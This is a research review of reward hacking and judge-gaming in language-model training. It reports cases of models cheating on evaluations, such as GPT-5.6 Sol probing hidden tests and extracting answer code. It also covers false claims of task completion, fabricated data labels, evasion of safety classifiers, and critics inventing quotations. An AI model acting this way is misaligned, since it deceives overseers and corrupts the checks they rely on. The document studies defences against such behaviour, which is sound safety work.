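The errors of more capable judges overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they came from different companies, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than their average of 92%. On a set of safety questions, the majority vote did worse than the average judge, at 68% compared with 71%.

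Hossain and colleagues also combined six frontier models with the five small ones. This panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier judges. The weaker models made different errors, but they also made more errors. On the safety questions, though, the mixed panel was the most accurate panel tested, at 71.3%.

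*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also found substantial overlap among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and 100 people had labelled each example. The nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.39, the formula limits that number to 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many similar judges a developer adds. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

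On all three of Kohli's main datasets, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. But Kohli used the correct labels to identify that judge, and it was not the same model on every dataset. A developer without labels might pick a poor judge, and a panel offers some protection against that. Some of the shared errors may also be due to the questions, because Kohli deliberately included many that the human labellers disagreed on.

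A panel of judges should protect better against junk replies that only one judge accepts. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, one recent Qwen model often accepted a lone "{", while another rejected nearly all junk. If the reward required both to accept, the policy would rarely be rewarded for writing "{", so training would be unlikely to reinforce it. Fluent but wrong answers that both judges accept would still be rewarded.

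## How often do today's strongest models pass the check without finishing the work?

Most of the experiments so far used small models that researchers could train themselves. With the strongest models of 2026, outsiders can usually test only the finished product, and what they can learn from a test depends on whether a program, a person or another model checks the work. Cases of models cheating on a program's tests provide little evidence about whether preference training teaches models to win over a judge. Results from tests judged by people or other models are more direct evidence.

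### Three answers from one test

METR, which evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In two examples, Sol targeted an automatic check rather than a judge. In one, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

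METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

Under the usual rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol's estimate rises more than 20-fold, to nearly seven working weeks.

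METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The first may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks if it had not cheated. The last credits the model with work it didn't do, and it lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the runs where Sol cheated removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, although its pass rate alone would have suggested a huge advance.

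### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

METR had already compared automated verdicts with human ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems, each with automated tests, from open-source software projects. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed patches (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

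Five models attempted 95 problems each. About 56% of their patches passed the tests, but the maintainers would have accepted only about 21%. This gap of 35 percentage points overstates the problem, because the maintainers also approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduced the average gap to 24 points. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept.

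The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, so these patches had passed the tests without completing the task. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality.

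The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the comparison, Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025.

Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports results from a benchmark by the company Cognition that judges code by maintainers' own criteria. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), met those criteria on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. The other 86.6% may include code that doesn't work at all, so the figure doesn't measure how often models pass tests without finishing the work. We also can't tell from it whether the gap that METR found has narrowed.

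Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* (2026) points out that tests from open-source projects often check one specific change, so they can reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

### Research graded by people who had done it themselves

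Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges who knew the task unusually well. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked one or more of each paper's authors to grade the results like conference submissions. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model built for tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to graphics processors.

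The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix only one bug in the agent software. But the human reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them too soon. They then presented the weak negative results as findings while more than half of their model budget was unspent.

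The agents could also consult model judges. Their own review subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and two of the three outside review tools were also critical. The third recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Relying on the most favourable of several judges can select for errors, much as best-of-N sampling does.

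However, the agents did not hide their failure. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had misrepresented data or experiments. The agents gave up attractive claims when the results went against them, although some of the study's collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result came close to reward hacking. The choice of check is the greater risk. Both projects would probably have passed a check on whether the code ran and the results could be reproduced, although neither had made much progress on its question.

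This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in similar ways. The model judges' rejections don't prove that the judges can recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a judge that rejects everything would have done just as well.

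### Rates that developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often models make misleading statements in the final message of a coding task, such as falsely claiming to have completed an action, checked their work or left something running in the background. Such statements could mislead a judge that reads only the final report, as the studies of customer-service agents found. GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that did not work, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

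These are large improvements, but Sol is a weak baseline because METR caught it cheating so often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates in normal use should be lower.

To test models under conditions closer to normal use, OpenAI had each one redo the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, while another language model simulated the tools. A monitoring model then checked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

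| Flags from the monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lower severity | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Higher severity | 0.135% of tasks | 0.063% of tasks |

The lower-severity group typically includes overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, but it also covers other behaviour, so the 13.62% is not the rate of false completion. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that an earlier monitor found deception and concealed uncertainty each in less than 1% of OpenAI's internal traffic. The two sets of figures come from different models, monitors and categories, so the difference between them doesn't show that such behaviour became more common.

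The drop from Sol to Astra is also hard to interpret. The monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Astra also did better on the two tests of what models tell users in their final messages. When METR tested Sol, it was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model's misbehaviour. It said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

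OpenAI's report also includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, of whether models fabricate results. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm that wrong data would cause. But at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned in 41% and 51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how the model behaves in general.

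The system card reports scores on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers with rubrics. Rubric rewards made answers much longer in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, and OpenAI notes that long answers can score higher on its medical benchmarks without being more useful. It therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 and Astra's from 68.2 to 64.7. Astra's answers were shorter on average, so length doesn't explain its lead over GPT-5.5. The correction adjusts only for length, so the models may still have pleased the grader in other ways.

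Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers, network restrictions or access limits in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that it did so to finish the user's task. This figure does not cover false claims about the work. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

Rates are far higher when a task has no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives these results:

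| Impossible task | Model | Hacking rate | With a prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using a graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

A model can pass an impossible task only by hacking, so hacking is easy to identify. But the rates are little help in estimating how often models hack ordinary tasks, which they can also pass by doing the work. The prompt against hacking reduced it in three of the four cases, which fits METR's view that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat.

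### Outside rankings

Two organisations have compared models from several developers. The security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking across 25 scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the results. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built CheatBench, which counts shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports the CheatBench results.

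| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% |
| Gemini | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% |

Both tests find much less cheating by Opus 5.5 than by Grok or Gemini, but they disagree about other models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, at 0.8%. On CheatBench, the second-lowest rate was 39%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, so any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least that often. The rates depend heavily on which scenarios a test includes. If Gray Swan weights its 25 scenarios equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others would score 4%.

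Most of these shortcuts exploit a scoring system rather than a judge's preferences, but some would also fool a judge. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that his team first noticed cheating in tests on freelance jobs, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A judge who saw only the image could easily accept it.

Outside testers are not always fully independent. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments and controls their conclusions, but it developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia and has worked with OpenAI to test Astra, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its findings on Sol, though it says the review did not change its conclusions.

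### Tracing the behaviour to a reward

Developers choose what to measure and how. When OpenAI slightly updated its test of whether models respect a blocked command, Sol's failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3%, although the model hadn't changed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators in Anthropic's tests come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, much as panels of similar judges share errors.

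Even an accurate rate would not show what caused the behaviour. OpenAI says it improved Astra through changes to everything from pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning, and that it penalises cheating across many tasks. It describes these rewards only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training relied on programs, reward models or people. Tests like CheatBench can't separate these causes either. IT Brew links the cheating to verifiable rewards, which don't involve a judge's preferences.

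OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned grading, rewards or monitoring slightly more often as training went on, though the size of the increase varied between datasets. A model might show this pattern whether it was learning to please a judge or to satisfy a grading program. OpenAI also distinguishes such reasoning from *oversight gaming*, in which the model acts on the reasoning in a way that undermines the test.

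The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra may share Sol's faults because OpenAI released the two less than two months apart and so probably trained them similarly. The post labels this argument speculative. The cause was similarly uncertain after the GPT-4o withdrawal. Training runs that differ only in the reward, like Zhou's, could settle such questions, but each run would cost far more with a frontier model.

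## Which changes to training reduce judge-gaming?

Researchers can change one part of training at a time in experiments on less expensive models. Several of these experiments test a remedy for judge-gaming, nearly always on maths or programming problems with known answers. The most ambitious remedy is *debate*, in which a second model argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides.

### A critic that argues against the answer

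Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths. The model wrote solutions as the solver and objected to them as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both the solution and the objection, then judged the solution. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share, so the critic gained only by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

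In the baseline, which had no critic, the solver learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

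| Reward during training | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

At its peak, debate recovered 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the correct answers:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 0.45$$

That percentage is uncertain because it is one small difference divided by another, and the 77.3% comes from a single run. If the true figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds.

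With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling as it did in the baseline. This matters more than the peak itself, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Debate is slower to train. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems.

### The critic's own gaming

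In early experiments, the critic had no length limit. Its objections grew longer, the judge favoured long objections, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because a solver that loses whatever it writes gets no signal about which answers are better.

The team responded with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. Training went similarly well under all three limits. But even a critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle error, so the limit probably also blocks some good objections.

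Even with the limits, much of the critic's output was bluster. It found skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also objected over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, wrote in capitals and called flaws catastrophic. Its prompt told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early on but rarely by the end, because confirming them brought it no reward. The reward also overrode instructions to the solver. When the team told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak, with or without a critic.

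Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because only the solver's first answer is used in deployment. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of its merits. However, the solver and the critic share the same parameters, so training that improves the solutions also rewards the deployed model for bluffing as a critic. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether that habit spreads to other tasks.

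The judge also limits what a critic can achieve. In a separate test, the team rewarded a critic for reaching the right verdict on a solution, and it learned reasonably well. It improved slowly when the reward depended on persuading the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy.

Giving the solver an extra turn to reply to the critic can partly make up for a weak judge. The team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge. With the stronger judge, the reply made no difference.

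### Less favourable evidence on debate

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was trained on easier maths problems. Accuracy rose, but so did judge-gaming, because the critic learned to make harsh, baseless objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic would agree that the solution was right, then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

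Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because, as in Rad and colleagues' model, training still helps as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the other team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The experiments do differ in this way, but the difference doesn't explain the critic's behaviour, which resembles that of Kenton and colleagues' own critic before they limited its length.

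Debate also depends on the judge using the critic's objections properly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming and logic puzzles, without training any models. In three of five model pairings, the judge's false-positive rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower when it heard a critic as well as the solver than when it heard only the solver defending its answer. In the other two, adding the critic had no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

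In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. For example, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. A developer could measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before training, although five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

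It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues briefly tried frozen critics and found them no better than the baseline. The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different conclusion using best-of-N selection as a substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 objections to each solution, and the group simulated stronger and weaker selection of both. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest raised its approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an objection reversed the fall in accuracy, but choosing the most effective objections made no measurable difference.

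One possible explanation is that selection leaves the solver unchanged, so it keeps making the kinds of mistake that a frozen critic can already spot. A solver in training could learn to make mistakes that the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that training would spread from one problem to others. Neither side's evidence is strong, because one used a small number of problems and the other's runs were preliminary.

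### Two formats that made things worse

Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler changes to the baseline. In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and gave the whole reward to the one it preferred. They hoped that a correct solution would expose the errors in a wrong one, but the policy gamed this judge faster than the ordinary one.

A judge comparing two solutions has to reward one even when both are wrong. If a policy is right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, both solutions are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. In these 58% of pairs, the judge's choice depends on something other than correctness. The real share is probably higher, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

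The second change made the solver write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The team speculates that the format diverted the model's effort from the maths.

Training on more problems may reduce judge-gaming. When training used only a fifth of the problems, the same sequence of events happened sooner. This fits the idea that a trick that fools the judge works on many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific and needs more varied practice.

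### A judge that answers first

Zhou's maths judge rejected most of the trained policy's wrong answers only when it had to state its own answer before comparing the two. When told to work out each problem, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to start with a line beginning "My answer:", although it could still see the policy's answer.

That figure comes from a subset with only about 90 wrong answers, of which the judge accepted one. But Zhou found the same rate on the full set of 1,319 questions when the judge solved each question without seeing the policy's answer. The method also worked for a Llama judge, which accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

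The reason is simple when answers have to match exactly. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

A judge that solves the problem itself and then compares answers accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate (strictly, its error rate on the problems that the policy gets wrong). Zhou's judge solved 93% of problems, which puts this ceiling at 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers usually differ. A judge that only looks at a proposed answer can exceed the ceiling, because the proposed answer biases the judge's own conclusion towards it. Zhou calls this effect anchoring.

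Zhou also used independent solving as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge had come to accept 89% on the same questions. With a Gemma policy and a Qwen judge, the share of wrong answers accepted stayed near 0.5% in all three runs. The method prevented gaming in both cases but barely changed the policy's accuracy at maths.

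In these training runs, the judge finished its own answer before seeing the policy's. Nobody has yet trained a policy against a judge that can see the policy's answer while writing its own. Such a policy might learn to write text that steers the judge's answer. Liu and colleagues' policy did something similar by inventing requirements, so hiding the policy's answer seems safer. The Gemma comparison also somewhat favors the method, because the independent judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge for up to 256.

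More importantly, the judge must be able to do the task itself. In the coding test with 16 programs per problem, an 8-billion-parameter judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 37.8 points, and writing a solution first reduced this gap to 22.7 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points, because most of the solutions it wrote were wrong and it was comparing programs with them.

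This is a serious problem when the policy is stronger than the judge. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved about 67% of the problems it was given. If it had answered first and graded against its own answers, it would have rejected correct solutions to roughly the other third and rewarded any solution that shared its mistakes. A critic can help because it only needs to point out an error that the judge can check.

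Two good essays on the same question can have almost nothing in common, so the policy's essay can differ from the judge's own and still be good. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests before reading the answer, but leaves this for future work. Writing the rubric in advance would stop the policy from influencing the criteria, but the judge could still apply them too generously, which was the main problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments.

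### Judges hardened against known tricks

A developer can also train a judge to reject tricks that have fooled other judges. Zhao and colleagues found that near-empty replies could pass, so they built a judge to resist them. Zhou notes that fluent solutions with wrong arithmetic are a different problem, since they contain no suspicious text to reject.

Lyu and colleagues provide the best evidence from training against a resistant judge. They used xVerify, a specialised grader with half a billion parameters that compares an answer with the correct one, and did not harden it themselves. It accepted each of their 14 kinds of junk reply on at most 0.4% of problems. No policy exploited it in six training runs, even though the researchers had taught the policies to write these replies.

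Specialised training does not guarantee that a judge resists gaming. The fine-tuned judge that policies exploited in both Huang and colleagues' and Lyu and colleagues' experiments was right about ordinary answers 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from, which was harder to exploit. Because accuracy on ordinary answers can improve while resistance gets worse, a developer who hardens a judge needs to test it directly on junk answers.

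Rewriting the judge's instructions takes less effort but seems to achieve less. None of Liu and colleagues' rewrites got the judge to catch the false refusals. Wahi revised a rubric for judging code over six rounds, and agreement with the reference scores levelled off. The only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge produced its output.

### Checks that a program can run

Another approach is to limit what the judge decides. In Wahi's revised system for improving an agent's instructions, a program first tests each proposed edit against fixed rules. A language model then grades the edit, and the system applies it only if it passes both checks. The system then measures the pass rate on the training cases again and keeps the edit only if the rate has not dropped.

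The system also limits what each model can do. The model that writes an edit can't run tests or apply the edit, and the model that grades the edit can't change anything. None of these models can read the file system, so they can't find stored answers as the earlier agents did.

A rule like this could have caught the judge in Wahi's early system that had stopped producing scores, since a program can easily check whether a reply contains a score.

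Wahi describes experience with a working system but includes no controlled comparison, and the system edits instructions instead of training a model. The system is still vulnerable to judge-gaming because the model that writes the edits receives the grader's objections after a rejection and can try again, up to three times. It can use those attempts to learn what satisfies the grader.

In training, a developer could apply the same principle by rewarding only code that passes its tests, and then having a judge score its readability. A persuasive but broken program would earn nothing. The tests need checking too, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* ran debates on one programming benchmark, found tests that did not match the task descriptions, and built a corrected version.

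Another drawback of programmatic rewards is that the policy can overfit to the training problems. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much larger with rewards for correct answers than with the judge. The policy rewarded for correct answers still reached the highest accuracy on new problems, so overfitting is a reason to train on many problems rather than to prefer a judge.

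### Limits on how far the policy may drift

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. If β sets the size of the penalty and *r* is the judge's reward, the ideal policy under this rule gives each answer *y* a probability of

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose the judge gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to the rest. Every accepted answer then becomes more likely by the same factor, relative to the rejected ones. The penalty determines how large the factor is, but it has no way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones that the judge also accepts.

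In Zhou's starting figures, the judge accepted 201 right answers and 515 wrong ones out of 1,000. If these were all answers to a single problem, a penalty with β = 1 would raise the pass rate from 72% to 87% and accuracy from 21% to 25%. With almost no penalty, the pass rate would approach 100% and accuracy would approach 28%. A stronger penalty keeps the gap between pass rate and accuracy closer to its original size by preventing the policy from learning much.

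A limit on drift should protect against rare junk replies on problems the policy can already solve some of the time, but do little about plausible mistakes that are common from the start. If the starting policy writes a junk reply once in 9,000 attempts and the judge always accepts it, training with β = 0.1 multiplies that reply's weight by about 22,000. It does the same for every correct answer the judge accepts, so the junk stays negligible on a problem the policy already solves a fifth of the time. On a problem where the policy never succeeds and the judge accepts no other answers, the junk would make up about 70% of replies.

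This is the mathematical ideal, and real training may end well before reaching it. The experiments are broadly consistent with it, but none tests it directly. Zhou's DPO training used β = 0.1 and at most 96 updates per round, and the pass rate still rose sharply. A similar penalty did not stop models from gaming Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges. In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' summarisation runs, the models with the loosest limits peaked earliest, which suggests that tighter limits at least delay the decline. Lyu and colleagues used no penalty, so we can't tell from their runs whether one would have stopped the junk from spreading.

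### A hidden sample during training

None of these remedies is reliable enough to use without monitoring. The most direct safeguard is to check the model's answers to a fixed set of problems against ground truth throughout training and compare the results with the judge's pass rate. Zhou calls this a hidden-anchor audit.

Tracking the judge's scores on new problems does not reliably reveal judge-gaming. Developers often use such scores to detect overfitting, and Wahi's system warns when the pass rate rises on training cases but not on held-out ones. But in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the reward rose on held-out problems too.

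A hidden sample would also reduce the advantage of debate, because a developer could use it to stop training the baseline near its peak of 72.6%, about 2 points below debate. Debate is therefore most valuable where no such sample exists, but nobody has measured whether it works on those tasks.

The sample must be fairly large to catch a gradual decline. If accuracy is around 73%, a developer who tests different problems each time needs roughly 1,700 answers per check for a 3-point fall to exceed the usual margin of error. Reusing the same problems would reduce that number. About a hundred answers would be enough to detect a large effect like the one in Zhou's main experiment. Developers also shouldn't use the sample to choose among many versions of a model, because the version that scores best may just have been lucky on those problems.

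Developers can spot some warning signs without knowing the correct answers. In the three of Zhou's five Gemma runs where the model gamed the judge, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%. In the other two runs, it was 12% and 23%. However, the wrong answers that fooled the judge in the main Qwen experiment became shorter, so developers can't rely on length in general.

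Wahi adds canary cases, which are test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score proves that something has gone wrong. Canary cases take little effort to add, but they catch only cheating that reaches them, such as copying from an answer key. A policy that persuades the judge with plausible mistakes might fail the canary cases and so look honest.

### An audit before training

A developer can estimate some of the risk before training starts. Zhou multiplies the judge's false-positive rate by the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, which gives the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. This was about 0.51 for the Qwen model that gamed its judge in every run and 0.41 for Gemma, which did so in three runs out of five. The effect was weaker in a Llama model that graded itself and accepted only 13% of its wrong answers. Developers can use the score to rank setups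 by risk, but not to predict what the policy will learn to do.

Lyu and colleagues recommend measuring the starting policy's exposure to each specific trick, which is the number of rewards the policy would collect from that trick per training step. They sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% of what a full run generates, and tested each judge on 471 problems. An exposure threshold of 1.92 correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with three judges they had set aside.

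The threshold applies to runs of 300 steps with 256 answers each. A developer would have to recalculate it for a longer run, because a rare pattern would have more time to accumulate rewards.

A developer can use exposure to decide which flaw to fix first, but models may then exploit the next one. Suppose three tricks have exposures of 4.3, 3.1 and 1.5. Blocking only the first leaves the second well above the threshold. When Lyu and colleagues patched judges this way, models soon exploited them again. The developer would need to block the first two tricks and then measure again, since a patched judge may accept different responses.

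Even the trick with an exposure of 1.5 might not be safe to ignore. In three of the runs with only two planted patterns, the pattern that took over had started with an exposure between 0.89 and 1.46. It spread only after the other pattern had spread, and Lyu and colleagues did not test whether it would have spread if they had blocked the other one.
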